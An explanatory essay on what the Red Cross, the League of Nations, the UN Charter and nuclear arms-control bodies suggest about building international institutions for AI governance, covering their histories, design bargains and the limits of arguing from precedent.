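# Lessons from the Red Cross, the United Nations and other international institutions for governing AI

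## What a precedent can show, and what an AI institution would have to do

International institutions are lasting bodies or sets of rules through which states or private groups cooperate across borders. Some, such as the United Nations (UN), are intergovernmental organisations. States create these by agreement and sit as their members, while a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the daily work. Others, such as the Red Cross, began with private citizens. Researchers, officials and several heads of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed international institutions for AI, and they often cite the older institutions as grounds for confidence. Sceptics reply that those institutions dealt with different problems in different times.

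The strongest hopeful claim is that states that deeply distrusted one another have repeatedly accepted common rules. The United States and the Soviet Union, with thousands of nuclear warheads between them, signed arms treaties that let each inspect the other's bases. They did this without becoming friends and without a world government above them, so rivalry between the United States and China cannot by itself rule out common rules for AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the case broadly, citing the inspections and technical help of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Trade Organization's binding procedure for settling disputes, and the health regulations under which states report epidemics. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former official of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, adds that governments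 swiftly set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and founded the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. Both bodies started among governments on good terms, though, so they are better evidence of speed than of cooperation between rivals.

### Possibility, template and warning

People use a precedent in at least three ways, and the evidence they need differs with the use.

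Precedents are most easily used to show that something is possible. A single case of a state accepting inspectors, for example, refutes the claim that states never do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI that surpasses human intelligence, discusses relevant precedents for each of its articles. It says that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible, but do not guarantee the intended results for AI.

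Even so, the case held under the conditions of its own time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva about the UN, "We would never be able to build this again." *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes the more general sceptical argument that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's historical work on early nuclear diplomacy, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, supports this view. They find that radical proposals got a serious hearing after 1945 because the bomb was spectacularly disruptive and a terrible war had left people feeling that ordinary politics had failed.

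A precedent can also serve as a template. Accascina (2026) treats the IAEA this way in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*. Its inspectors work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material, which gives countries with no nuclear industry an assurance they could not produce for themselves. Britain and the United States already test leading AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. When a precedent is used as a template, the likeness between the two technologies matters a great deal, because inspectors need something they can inspect. It also matters which likeness one picks. *Look to the Skies* recommends civil aviation instead, arguing that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of ordinary life.

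Some precedents serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the UN. Nations would have surrendered atomic technology to an international body with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. They infer that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

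Hatz's review is the most systematic look at how scholars handle such comparisons, at least for the nuclear case. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She excluded work that only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons, and kept 43 studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

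Hatz's central finding is that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Writers borrow concepts from it, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they turn mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. They also draw cautionary lessons and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to win a hearing for equally bold ones now. Critics usually attack the comparison by listing differences, such as the fact that a bomb is one kind of weapon while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz accepts that copying a nuclear policy directly does require close similarity, and most of the studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of that model.

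This finding concerns how scholars use history and leaves open whether their lessons are correct. The selection rules limited the sample to authors who had already found something in the nuclear record to base advice on. Many of them also reexamine the same few episodes, so the forty-three studies provide far fewer than forty-three independent pieces of evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves raise the problem of arguing from a sample of one.

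Some warnings probably also need more similarity than Hatz allows. The argument "the Baruch Plan failed, so a similar plan for AI would fail" holds only if the cause of the failure, Soviet suspicion of an American monopoly, has a counterpart today. Other warnings rest on a difference between the technologies. If a scheme worked for uranium because inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, then the difficulty of measuring software is a reason to doubt the scheme for AI.

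### Survival and effectiveness

An institution can survive without achieving anything. Its effectiveness is the difference it makes to behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. It is easy to confuse survival with effectiveness when arguing from history, because we can observe that an institution has survived but not what would have happened in its absence.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a treaty can last and have wide support without a demonstrated effect. It came into force in 2021 with the support of more than seventy countries and remains in force. Pope Leo XIV, in his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), calls it an important step that risks staying largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for its members, none of which has any. Its supporters hope it will slowly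 make such weapons disreputable everywhere, which would count as an effect if someone could demonstrate it.

Poor results are not enough to show that an institution was ineffective either. In 2010 two UN agencies set up a Broadband Commission to promote internet access, and 2.2 billion people are still offline. Stokel-Walker takes this to illustrate the limits of voluntary initiatives. That may be right, but showing it would require an estimate of how many people would be offline without the Commission.

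States may also do what a rule requires for reasons of their own. The European powers had renounced poison gas by treaty before the Second World War and did not use it against one another in battle. Paul Scharre, in a chapter of *Army of None* (2018) that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts, attributes this restraint mainly to reciprocity rather than to the treaty. Each side kept the rule because the other kept it and would stop if the rule were broken. As evidence, he notes that Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but neither used gas on enemies who could retaliate with it. He thinks international agreements still help by giving both sides a line to coordinate on, especially one as clear as "no gas".

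Anyone applying a precedent to AI would also need to ask whether the conditions that made the institution or rule work are present in the new case. Reciprocity over poison gas, for example, required that both sides have gas and that the victim of an attack be certain to notice it.

### What an AI institution might have to do

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

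People who think about rules for AI are interested in compute because it depends on physical chips, and a few countries dominate their supply. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales to China of some AI chips or the machines that make them. This leverage may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many others will later be able to afford a capability that only a few companies can afford today.

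States might want joint rules largely out of self-interest. Harm from AI crosses borders. Someone in one country can use a model trained in a second to attack hospitals in a third, whose own regulations will do little to prevent it. Many governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) observes that most countries in Africa and the wider Global South consume AI models rather than produce them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the resulting fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. States also have a trade motive, since developers may hold back from countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

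Competition is the harder part. A government that imposes costly safety rules alone fears losing ground to one that does not, so two rivals may each refuse to move first even if both would prefer shared restraint to a race. The Mail & Guardian article describes Washington and Beijing in roughly this position and concludes that their mistrust strengthens the case for standards with international verification, which lets parties check that the others are keeping an agreement. But mistrust also makes verification hard to negotiate. Ho and colleagues note that states may stay out of an agreement because they expect others to cheat in secret, or because they fear that inspectors will steal their secrets.

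The tasks vary a good deal. Ho and colleagues grouped them under four institutional models, each with historical counterparts. The eleven co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would have to deal with.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the technology's risks and benefits. It would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists and government representatives review key documents line by line. Ho and colleagues count 14,000 scientific papers behind one recent IPCC assessment. They saw relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI for a commission to assess, and no settled discipline to shield the commission from political pressure.

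An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do. Comparable institutions are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force and the IAEA, which differ widely in how intrusive they are. The first two examine whether governments have adopted good regulations. The IAEA operates safeguards, a system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material, and the AI equivalent might be inspections of large data centres. States could encourage others to join by refusing AI imports from countries that lack certification, just as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. However, international standards take a long time to write, and the technology is changing fast.

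A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI systems and share access with countries that lack them, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with vaccines. Ho and colleagues also compare it to the authority proposed after the Second World War to hold atomic technology, which was never created. Because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes, sharing its benefits widely may also spread its dangers.

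An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would bring together researchers, engineers and compute to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Companies might refuse it proper access to their models for fear of theft, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

These bodies require very different things from their members. CERN needs money and scientists, while an inspectorate needs governments to open their most sensitive facilities to foreigners. CERN's long life is therefore weak evidence about an inspectorate's prospects, and the fact that states have built institutions before is too general to support any particular design.

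### The selection problem

Even a well-matched precedent can mislead, because lists of encouraging examples consist mostly of institutions that still exist. CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* describes two failed UN efforts that these lists seldom include, although their subject, the control of information, is arguably closer to AI than uranium is. In 1948 a conference in Geneva tried to reach a universal agreement on freedom of information, but the early Cold War blocked it. In the 1970s and 1980s, prompted by the arrival of communication satellites, developing countries sought a "New World Information and Communication Order". That project broke down in a dispute over media control and the free flow of news, and formally ended in 1991. The article also describes a success, a 2003 UN summit that produced a common declaration on the information society.

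If governments try to build ten institutions and two last, someone who looks only at those two will see a perfect record. They may also credit the survivors' success to features, such as a strong secretariat, that the eight failures also had.

The other half of the problem is that states tend to join agreements that require what they already meant to do. Compliance can then be complete while the agreement has almost no effect, as with countries that have no nuclear weapons and promise not to acquire any. Scharre lists exploding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons that modify the environment among the bans that have fared relatively well, and he remarks that a ban can be easier to achieve while a weapon's military value is still uncertain. Perhaps governments gave up little in some of these cases. That explanation doesn't fit chemical weapons well, though they are also on his list, because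 armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War. The opposite distortion can occur when governments create a body only once a problem has become severe, because its raw results will then make it look worse than it is.

An AI treaty could soon have this problem. If its main duty were to let government experts test new models before release, the United States and Britain could comply from the first day by continuing the voluntary testing they already do. The treaty's compliance record would be excellent, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the treaty had made anyone safer.

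## How the Red Cross began, grew and lasted

The Red Cross is among the oldest institutions that people cite as a model for governing AI. Its core is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. The ICRC has no member states, but 196 states are parties to treaties that give it tasks in wartime. It belongs to a wider movement of 191 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and a federation that links them. International humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight and protects people who are not fighting, developed alongside the Red Cross.

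### From Solferino to the first Geneva Convention

On 24 June 1859, French and Sardinian troops beat an Austrian army near Solferino in northern Italy. By evening about 40,000 men lay dead or wounded, and there was almost no one to look after the wounded. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had come to see the French emperor about his troubled ventures in Algeria, arrived that night. He set his business aside and spent several days organising local people to nurse soldiers from both sides.

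In 1862 Henry Dunant published *A Memory of Solferino* at his own expense and sent copies to politicians and generals across Europe. The book proposed that each country set up a society of volunteers, ready to nurse the wounded when war came. Citizens could start forming these societies themselves. The book also proposed a treaty, which only states could make, to treat the wounded and the people caring for them as neutral.

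A Geneva charity, the Society for Public Welfare, took up the book. In February 1863 it appointed a subcommittee of five to write a memorandum for a congress in Berlin. The members were Dunant, the lawyer Gustave Moynier, the doctors Louis Appia and Théodore Maunoir, and Guillaume-Henri Dufour, a famous Swiss general. Although all five lived in Geneva, they declared themselves a permanent international committee at their first meeting.

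That October they hosted a conference. Thirty-six people came, eighteen of them official delegates from fourteen governments, including France, Prussia, Austria, Russia and Britain. The conference called for national relief societies and for neutrality for the wounded, and it chose a white armlet with a red cross as a common sign. Its decisions did not bind governments, so the committee needed a state to invite them to negotiate a treaty. The Swiss government called a diplomatic conference in August 1864. Sixteen countries sent delegates and twelve signed the first Geneva Convention: Baden, Belgium, Denmark, France, Hesse, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Prussia, Spain, Switzerland and Württemberg. The United States did not ratify it until 1882, according to the AFS Archive.

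The treaty's ten articles, available in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies*, required armies to respect military hospitals and ambulances as neutral as long as they sheltered the sick or wounded and no military force held them. Medical staff and chaplains were also neutral while on duty. If the enemy overran their hospital, they could go on working there or return to their own side. Armies had to collect and care for wounded soldiers of any nation and send home those unfit for further service. Civilians who helped the wounded would remain free, and anyone who took in a wounded man would not have to lodge troops. Hospitals would fly a red cross on a white ground next to the national flag. The commanders-in-chief would work out the details.

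The treaty provided for no inspectors, penalties or court. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, each side accused the other of violating it. Afterwards, Moynier proposed an international tribunal to try offenders, but no government took up the proposal.

### How a private committee acquired public duties

The 1864 treaty did not mention the Geneva committee or the volunteer societies. The societies gained legal recognition when the treaty was revised in 1906. The revised treaty (*Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded and Sick*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) gave their volunteers the same protection as army medics if their own government had authorised them and they submitted to military law. A society from a neutral country needed the consent of its own government and of the army it wanted to help. The revised treaty still gave the committee no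 role.

The committee's work expanded during the First World War. It opened an agency for prisoners of war in October 1914, and by the end of the year about 1,200 people worked there, most of them volunteers. By the end of the war the agency had forwarded about 20 million letters and messages, and its card index eventually held some 7 million records. Forty-one delegates inspected 524 prison camps. Governments let them in although no Geneva Convention required it, presumably because each wanted news of its own men in enemy hands.

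Governments wrote the committee's work for prisoners of war into law after that work had begun. According to lagen.nu's *Geneva Convention on Prisoners of War, 1929*, the existing rules on prisoners had proved imprecise during the First World War, and warring states had filled some of the gaps with special agreements in 1917 and 1918. A Red Cross conference asked for a dedicated treaty in 1921, and governments adopted one in 1929. According to the ICRC's *Geneva Convention of 27 July 1929 relative to the treatment of prisoners*, the treaty gave the committee a specific task in forwarding information on prisoners and recognised a more general mandate in Article 88, which the committee used as the basis for its camp visits in the Second World War. One key sentence provided only that the treaty's rules did not restrict the committee's humanitarian work, so it protected what the committee already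 did more than it granted new powers.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 went much further, covering the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. They gave ICRC delegates a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians in wars between states. Governments were more sensitive about civil wars. In those, an article common to all four conventions says the ICRC "may offer its services" (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), and the parties may refuse. Two Protocols of 1977 added rules on attacks that endanger civilians and on the conduct of civil wars. The first also obliges warring parties to give the ICRC whatever facilities they can for its work. The United States has ratified neither Protocol.

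The ICRC's statutes (2025) still describe it as an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but with a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. Switzerland recognised its international legal personality in the *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss Federal Council* (1993). In violence that falls short of armed conflict, the ICRC's mandate comes from the statutes of the Red Cross movement rather than the Geneva Conventions.

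The committee got its first treaty task only after sixty-six years and a world war. That delay should worry anyone who hopes a private AI body could acquire public duties in the same way. The law also expanded most after large wars, which fits the sceptical view that international institutions change mainly after crises.

### What armies gained

One common explanation for the ICRC's long life is its narrow purpose. The 1864 rules dealt with men who could no longer fight. An army lost very little by sparing them, and every army wanted its own wounded back.

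The slow progress on civilians supports this explanation. In 1934 a Red Cross conference adopted a draft treaty to protect civilians in wartime. Most governments showed little interest, and no such treaty was in force when the Second World War began. Civilians live near factories, railways and ports, so a promise to protect them could have limited how a government fought. States accepted a convention on civilians only in 1949, and its rules mostly concern people already in enemy hands. States did not agree on detailed limits on bombardment until 1977.

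The ICRC broadened its work from wounded soldiers to prisoners, then to civilians and to detainees in civil wars, and it protested against poison gas during the First World War. But it limited the judgements it passed on wars. It did not say which side was right to fight, so a government could accept its help without conceding anything about the cause.

Reciprocity is a second explanation, because both sides in a war usually hold prisoners. The 1906 treaty made its obligations reciprocal, since they lapsed if even one belligerent had not joined. Germany's conduct in the Second World War seems to support this explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of reciprocity, because Nazi racial doctrine also affected how Germany treated prisoners. Most British and American prisoners in German camps survived, and Germany knew that Britain and the United States held many Germans. The Soviet Union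 had not joined the 1929 treaty on prisoners, and historians usually estimate that about 3.3 million of some 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died. Germany starved Soviet prisoners in huge numbers in the first winter of the campaign, when it expected to win quickly and perhaps gave little thought to retaliation.

Reciprocity can also worsen the treatment of prisoners. During a raid on Dieppe in 1942, Allied troops tied up German captives. Germany responded by shackling British and Canadian prisoners, and Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. Ending the shackling took months of diplomacy, with the ICRC and the Swiss government as go-betweens.

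In its 1866 war with Austria, Prussia announced that it would observe the Geneva Convention even though Austria had not joined. Prussia did not insist that Austria do the same, though it was winning and so gave up little by showing restraint. Austria joined the convention during the war.

The shared emblem helped in a more practical way, because soldiers have to recognise a hospital before they can spare it, and a red cross on white is easy to see from a distance. Governments agreed in 1906 to protect the sign against commercial use and to punish its misuse in war. But the sign was less universal than its designers had hoped. They had reversed the colours of the Swiss flag, but Ottoman soldiers took the cross for a Christian symbol, so the Ottoman Empire used a red crescent instead when it fought Russia in the 1870s. States formally accepted the crescent in 1929. Israel's relief society,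 which used a red Star of David, joined the movement only in 2006, after states had agreed on a third sign with no religious meaning, the red crystal. The movement survived by giving up the idea of a single sign, but settling the matter took more than a century.

### Neutrality and the all-Swiss committee

Only Swiss citizens sit on the ICRC's governing body, and until 1923 they had to be citizens of Geneva. The usual defence is that a board of delegates from many countries would argue over every war in its own meetings. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *The ICRC*, says that an Assembly of 15 to 20 Swiss nationals ensures the organisation's independence and neutrality. On the same page, the department describes Switzerland as one of the ICRC's largest donors and says that this funding furthers Swiss foreign policy. A Swiss board may well keep other governments out of the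 ICRC's decisions, but it does not make the ICRC independent of Switzerland.

In 1919 Henry Davison, who had led the American Red Cross's war effort, seriously challenged this arrangement. He wanted a truly international body to replace the committee, whose members he called "amiable but somewhat ineffective Geneva gentlemen". He founded the League of Red Cross Societies, now the federation, with the societies of five victorious powers. The committee refused to give way. Davison died in 1922, and after years of friction the two bodies divided the work between them. The league had richer backers, but it could hardly have presented itself as neutral to the defeated countries when only victors had founded it. Davison's early death may also have helped the committee keep its role.

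Neutrality gave the committee access and made it useful to both sides. Its drawback was clearest on 14 October 1942, when the members met in Geneva to decide whether to speak out.

The members of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) met to consider a draft appeal to all the warring powers. The draft was cautious. It referred in general terms to deportations, hostages and the bombing of civilians, and did not name Germany or mention Jews, although the committee had by then received credible reports of mass murder. Most of the members who spoke early in the meeting were in favour. Philipp Etter, a member who was then also President of the Swiss Confederation, spoke against it. Carl Burckhardt, one of the committee's leading figures, preferred to approach governments quietly. The committee dropped the appeal. The historian Jean-Claude Favez reconstructed the episode from the ICRC's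 archives in *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*.

The members had reasons not to make an appeal. No treaty in force protected civilians against this kind of persecution, so the committee had no legal standing. An appeal might have angered the German government into shutting delegates out of the prisoner-of-war camps, where the committee was doing real good. It might well have achieved nothing. The killing continued after the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942.

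These reasons are open to dispute. The Allies held German prisoners, so Germany also had an interest in the exchange of news and parcels and might not have carried out such a threat. A neutral body could also have reached people who dismissed Allied statements as propaganda, including officials in countries allied with Germany. In Budapest in 1944, the ICRC's delegate Friedrich Born issued protective papers and placed children's homes under Red Cross protection, which suggests that bolder action was sometimes possible, at least late in the war and outside Germany. In the summer of 1944, another delegate visited the Theresienstadt ghetto, which the Germans had made to look better for the visit, and wrote a favourable report.

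Etter's part also raises doubt about the committee's independence from the Swiss government. Switzerland was surrounded by Axis-controlled territory and had good reason not to provoke Germany. *The Humanitarians* (2005), a largely sympathetic study of the ICRC by the political scientist David Forsythe, criticises the committee for bending to Swiss national interests in these years. The ICRC later accepted the main point of this criticism. In 2015 its president, Peter Maurer, said that it had lost its moral compass during the war.

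The ICRC's failure to help civilians did little to threaten its survival. The organisation received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1944, and in 1949 governments gave it new duties towards civilians.

### The price of confidentiality

When ICRC delegates find abuse in a prison, they normally report it only to the authorities responsible, who give them access in exchange for this confidentiality. The ICRC reserves the right to speak publicly if serious violations continue and private appeals have failed, but it seldom does. Forsythe told Swissinfo, in *The ICRC today is a paradox*, that the organisation has "liberal goals, but conservative means". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the ICRC's confidentiality in 1999, when it ruled that prosecutors could not call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness.

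Confidentiality gets ICRC delegates into places of detention. The ICRC's *Annual Report 2025 Overview* records 1,437 visits to 557 places of detention, which held more than 678,000 people. It also states that the ICRC raised protection concerns with the responsible parties in 84% of the contexts where it worked, and that those parties received 80% of these concerns positively. A party can receive a concern positively without changing its behaviour, and outsiders have little means of checking because the exchanges are confidential.

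The ICRC's confidential exchanges about the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq eventually became public. Its delegates saw American guards mistreating detainees there in October 2003 and complained privately. The army opened its criminal investigation the following January, after a soldier handed in photographs. The scandal became public that spring, and the ICRC's report leaked soon afterwards. The soldier's disclosure seems to have done more than the ICRC's private complaints. But if the ICRC had routinely published its findings, no trained outsider would have been able to inspect the prison and record the conditions inside.

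The best-known protest against the ICRC's silence grew out of the Nigerian civil war. In 1967 Nigeria's eastern region declared independence as Biafra, and the federal government blockaded it. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred thousand to more than two million, most from hunger and disease. The ICRC tried to negotiate relief flights acceptable to both sides. When the two sides could not agree on terms, it flew at night and at its own risk. In June 1969 a Nigerian fighter shot down a Red Cross plane. The ICRC suspended its flights, and the Nigerian government then took away its role as coordinator of relief. Church groups kept flying without permission.

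Some French doctors who worked for the Red Cross in Biafra, including Bernard Kouchner, had signed a pledge not to speak about what they saw. They came home convinced that the Nigerian government was deliberately starving a population and that silence made them accomplices. They broke the pledge and campaigned in public. In 1971 several of them joined medical journalists to found Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which became famous for combining medical care with public testimony.

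The doctors spoke of genocide, but the mass killing that many feared did not happen after Biafra surrendered in 1970. Biafra's leaders had used pictures of starving children to win support abroad, and some historians think that the airlift prolonged the war by bringing in money and giving cover to arms flights. MSF's first charter told its members to refrain from public judgements, much as the Red Cross did, and its habit of speaking out developed over the following years.

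An unplanned division of labour followed. MSF can denounce a government and risk expulsion, partly because another organisation may remain in the prisons. This supports the ICRC's confidentiality as one method among several, but it is a poor argument for making it the only one.

### The charge that it made war easier

National societies gave the movement money, volunteers and political support in their own countries. They spread quickly, reaching 45 by 1914, because they suited the patriotism of the time. Governments encouraged them and rulers lent them prestige.

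In *Champions of Charity* (1996), a hostile history built on these ties, John Hutchinson argued that the societies became auxiliaries of their armies and that the movement helped states wage war, whatever its founders had intended. Volunteers took over part of the cost of caring for the wounded. Red Cross work drew civilians, especially women, into the war effort, and it made war look more humane than it was. Florence Nightingale had raised a similar objection in the 1860s, fearing that volunteer societies would relieve governments of their own duties and so make war easier.

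The treaties give some support to the first part of the argument, since the 1906 rule put volunteers under military law. The German Red Cross under the Nazis is the extreme case. The ICRC kept working with it even though it expelled its Jewish members and was run by an SS doctor implicated in experiments on prisoners.

The claim that the movement made war more likely or longer is much harder to establish. Defenders of the Red Cross answer that cheap nursing was not why governments went to war in 1914, and that they kept fighting for four years at a cost far greater than anything volunteers could save them. Armies were also building up their own medical services for military reasons. Hutchinson would need a case in which the movement changed a government's decision, and such a case is hard to find. His argument about morale is more plausible, because belief in a humane war could help a public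 endure it, but nobody has measured that effect. The defenders' evidence is also incomplete, because they can count the parcels and letters but not how many people would have died without the Red Cross.

Hutchinson's account of why the societies survived is quite persuasive. They lasted partly because governments found them useful, and that usefulness limited how far they could oppose their governments.

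### The ICRC in 2026

The ICRC is now very large but short of money. It had 17,691 staff and worked in more than 90 countries in 2025, according to its annual report. That year it spent 1.94 billion Swiss francs and took in 1.76 billion, almost 15% less than the year before. Private citizens founded the ICRC, but it now depends on states for most of its income. Governments and the European Commission provided 84% of the contributions.

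For 2026 the ICRC cut its budget to 1.8 billion francs, 17% below 2025, with 1.6 billion planned for operations and about 200 million for its headquarters (ICRC, 2026). It also announced the loss of about 2,900 full-time positions, roughly a third of them through voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. GDN Online put the job losses at about 15% of staff and reported that the United States, the largest donor, was among the governments reducing support. An earlier ICRC update had announced about 1,800 job losses in 2023, when the revised budget was 2.4 billion francs, so the budget has shrunk by a quarter since then. In September 2026 the ICRC's *Renewed Appeal 2026* warned that chronic underfunding increasingly threatened its ability to help.

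Its workers are also in danger. In March 2025 Israeli troops killed fifteen rescue workers near Rafah in Gaza, eight of them medics of the Palestine Red Crescent. The UN counted 383 aid workers killed worldwide in 2024, a record at the time. On 23 September 2026 signatories of a new Declaration for the Protection of Humanitarian Personnel held their first meeting. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), linked the protection of aid workers to that of civilians generally in *The safety of humanitarian personnel is inseparable from the safety of all civilians*. Medical staff have had legal protection since 1864, but governments evidently see a need to promise it again. Death tolls alone do not show how well armies obey the law, because they also rise when there are more wars and more aid workers in them. The ICRC counted more than 130 armed conflicts in 2025.

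### What private initiative achieved

Five private citizens set the agenda for a treaty that a dozen governments signed within eighteen months of the group's first meeting. They could do so partly because they had no stake in any army and asked for something generals could easily grant. Dunant, the founder, went bankrupt in 1867 and soon lost his place on the committee, but the work continued without him.

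The Red Cross still needed states at every stage, however. The Swiss government convened the conference, and armies decided whether to follow the rules. Dunant's second campaign shows how much state support mattered. In the 1870s he helped lead a private society that wanted a treaty on prisoners of war and called an international conference for 1874. Russia then convened its own, much broader conference on the laws of war in Brussels, which absorbed the private plan. The governments drafted a declaration that none of them ratified, and states did not agree on binding rules for prisoners until 1899. Dunant had a similar humanitarian aim and was far more famous than in 1863, but this time no government was willing to carry a modest proposal through.

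Even with that comparison, we cannot tell which of the ICRC's features made it last, because for most of its life it has been Swiss, neutral, discreet and useful to armies all at once. Its founders also began by asking little of the great powers. A private group that asked governments or companies to slow down their most valuable AI work would be asking for much more. If it depended on those companies for money or access, it would also lack the Geneva committee's distance from the competing parties.

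## How the United Nations was designed and why it has lasted

The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1920, asked much more of governments than the founders of the Red Cross had. Its members promised to submit their disputes to outsiders before fighting over them, and to cut off trade with any member that broke this promise and went to war. By 1936 the League had plainly failed to hold them to these promises. The diplomats who designed the United Nations had watched the League fail, and they wrote several parts of the UN's founding treaty, the Charter, in response to particular failures.

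### What went wrong with the League

President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to create the League, but the US Senate twice refused to approve the treaty containing its founding document, the Covenant. The world's largest economy therefore never joined, which weakened the League's main weapon, economic sanctions, because a country under sanctions could still trade with the United States.

Most decisions of the League's Council and Assembly needed the agreement of every member present. In September 1931 Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria from China. The following month thirteen Council members voted for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but Japan voted against it, so it had no legal force. The League then sent a commission of inquiry. By the time its report appeared, more than a year after the invasion, Japan had set up a puppet state. In February 1933 the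 Assembly adopted a report condemning the occupation by 42 votes to 1, under a procedure that did not count the disputing parties' votes. Japan's delegates walked out, and the League imposed no sanctions.

The League of Nations Covenant let any member leave on two years' notice. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933 and Italy in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland.

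Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within days, fifty governments in the League agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, and by mid-November members were refusing to sell Italy arms, lend it money or buy its goods. But they did not ban sales of oil, which the Italian army could not do without, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini towards Hitler, and they doubted that an oil ban would work while American companies could make up the shortfall. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

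The unanimity rule helps to explain the failure over Manchuria, but it did not prevent sanctions against Italy. The leading members chose weak sanctions because they cared more about Germany than about Ethiopia. Better rules might not have changed that choice.

### The bargain of 1944–45

| Weakness of the League | Answer in the UN Charter |
|---|---|
| The United States never joined | A permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China |
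| Any member could block most decisions | Only the five permanent members can block a Council decision alone; it otherwise needs nine votes out of fifteen, originally seven out of eleven (Article 27) |
| Each government decided for itself whether to apply sanctions | All members must carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), which can include sanctions and military force |
| Members could leave on two years' notice | No withdrawal clause |
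| The League had no troops | Members promise to hold forces ready for the Council (Article 43); none has ever signed the necessary agreement |

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted most of the United Nations' design in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. They agreed that the great powers would have a veto, but disagreed about whether a power could use it in its own disputes. The Soviet Union wanted no exceptions to the veto. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may veto sanctions or force against itself. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so one power cannot keep a subject off the agenda.

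The United States wanted the veto too. The Senate was very unlikely to accept a Council that could send Americans to war against their government's wishes. With the veto in place, the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

Fifty states met in San Francisco that spring to complete the text, and many of the smaller ones objected to the veto. Australia proposed that it should not apply to any decision on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Ten delegations voted for this, twenty voted against and fifteen abstained. Tom Connally, a Texan senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft as he told the objectors that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter.

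As part of the bargain, Article 17 lets the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, set the budget and divide the cost among the members, who must pay. Under Article 19, a member that owes two full years' dues or more loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it cannot pay. The drafters also made the arrangement hard for later majorities to change. An amendment under Article 108 needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so none of the five can lose its veto without its consent.

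### How the UN changed without a new Charter

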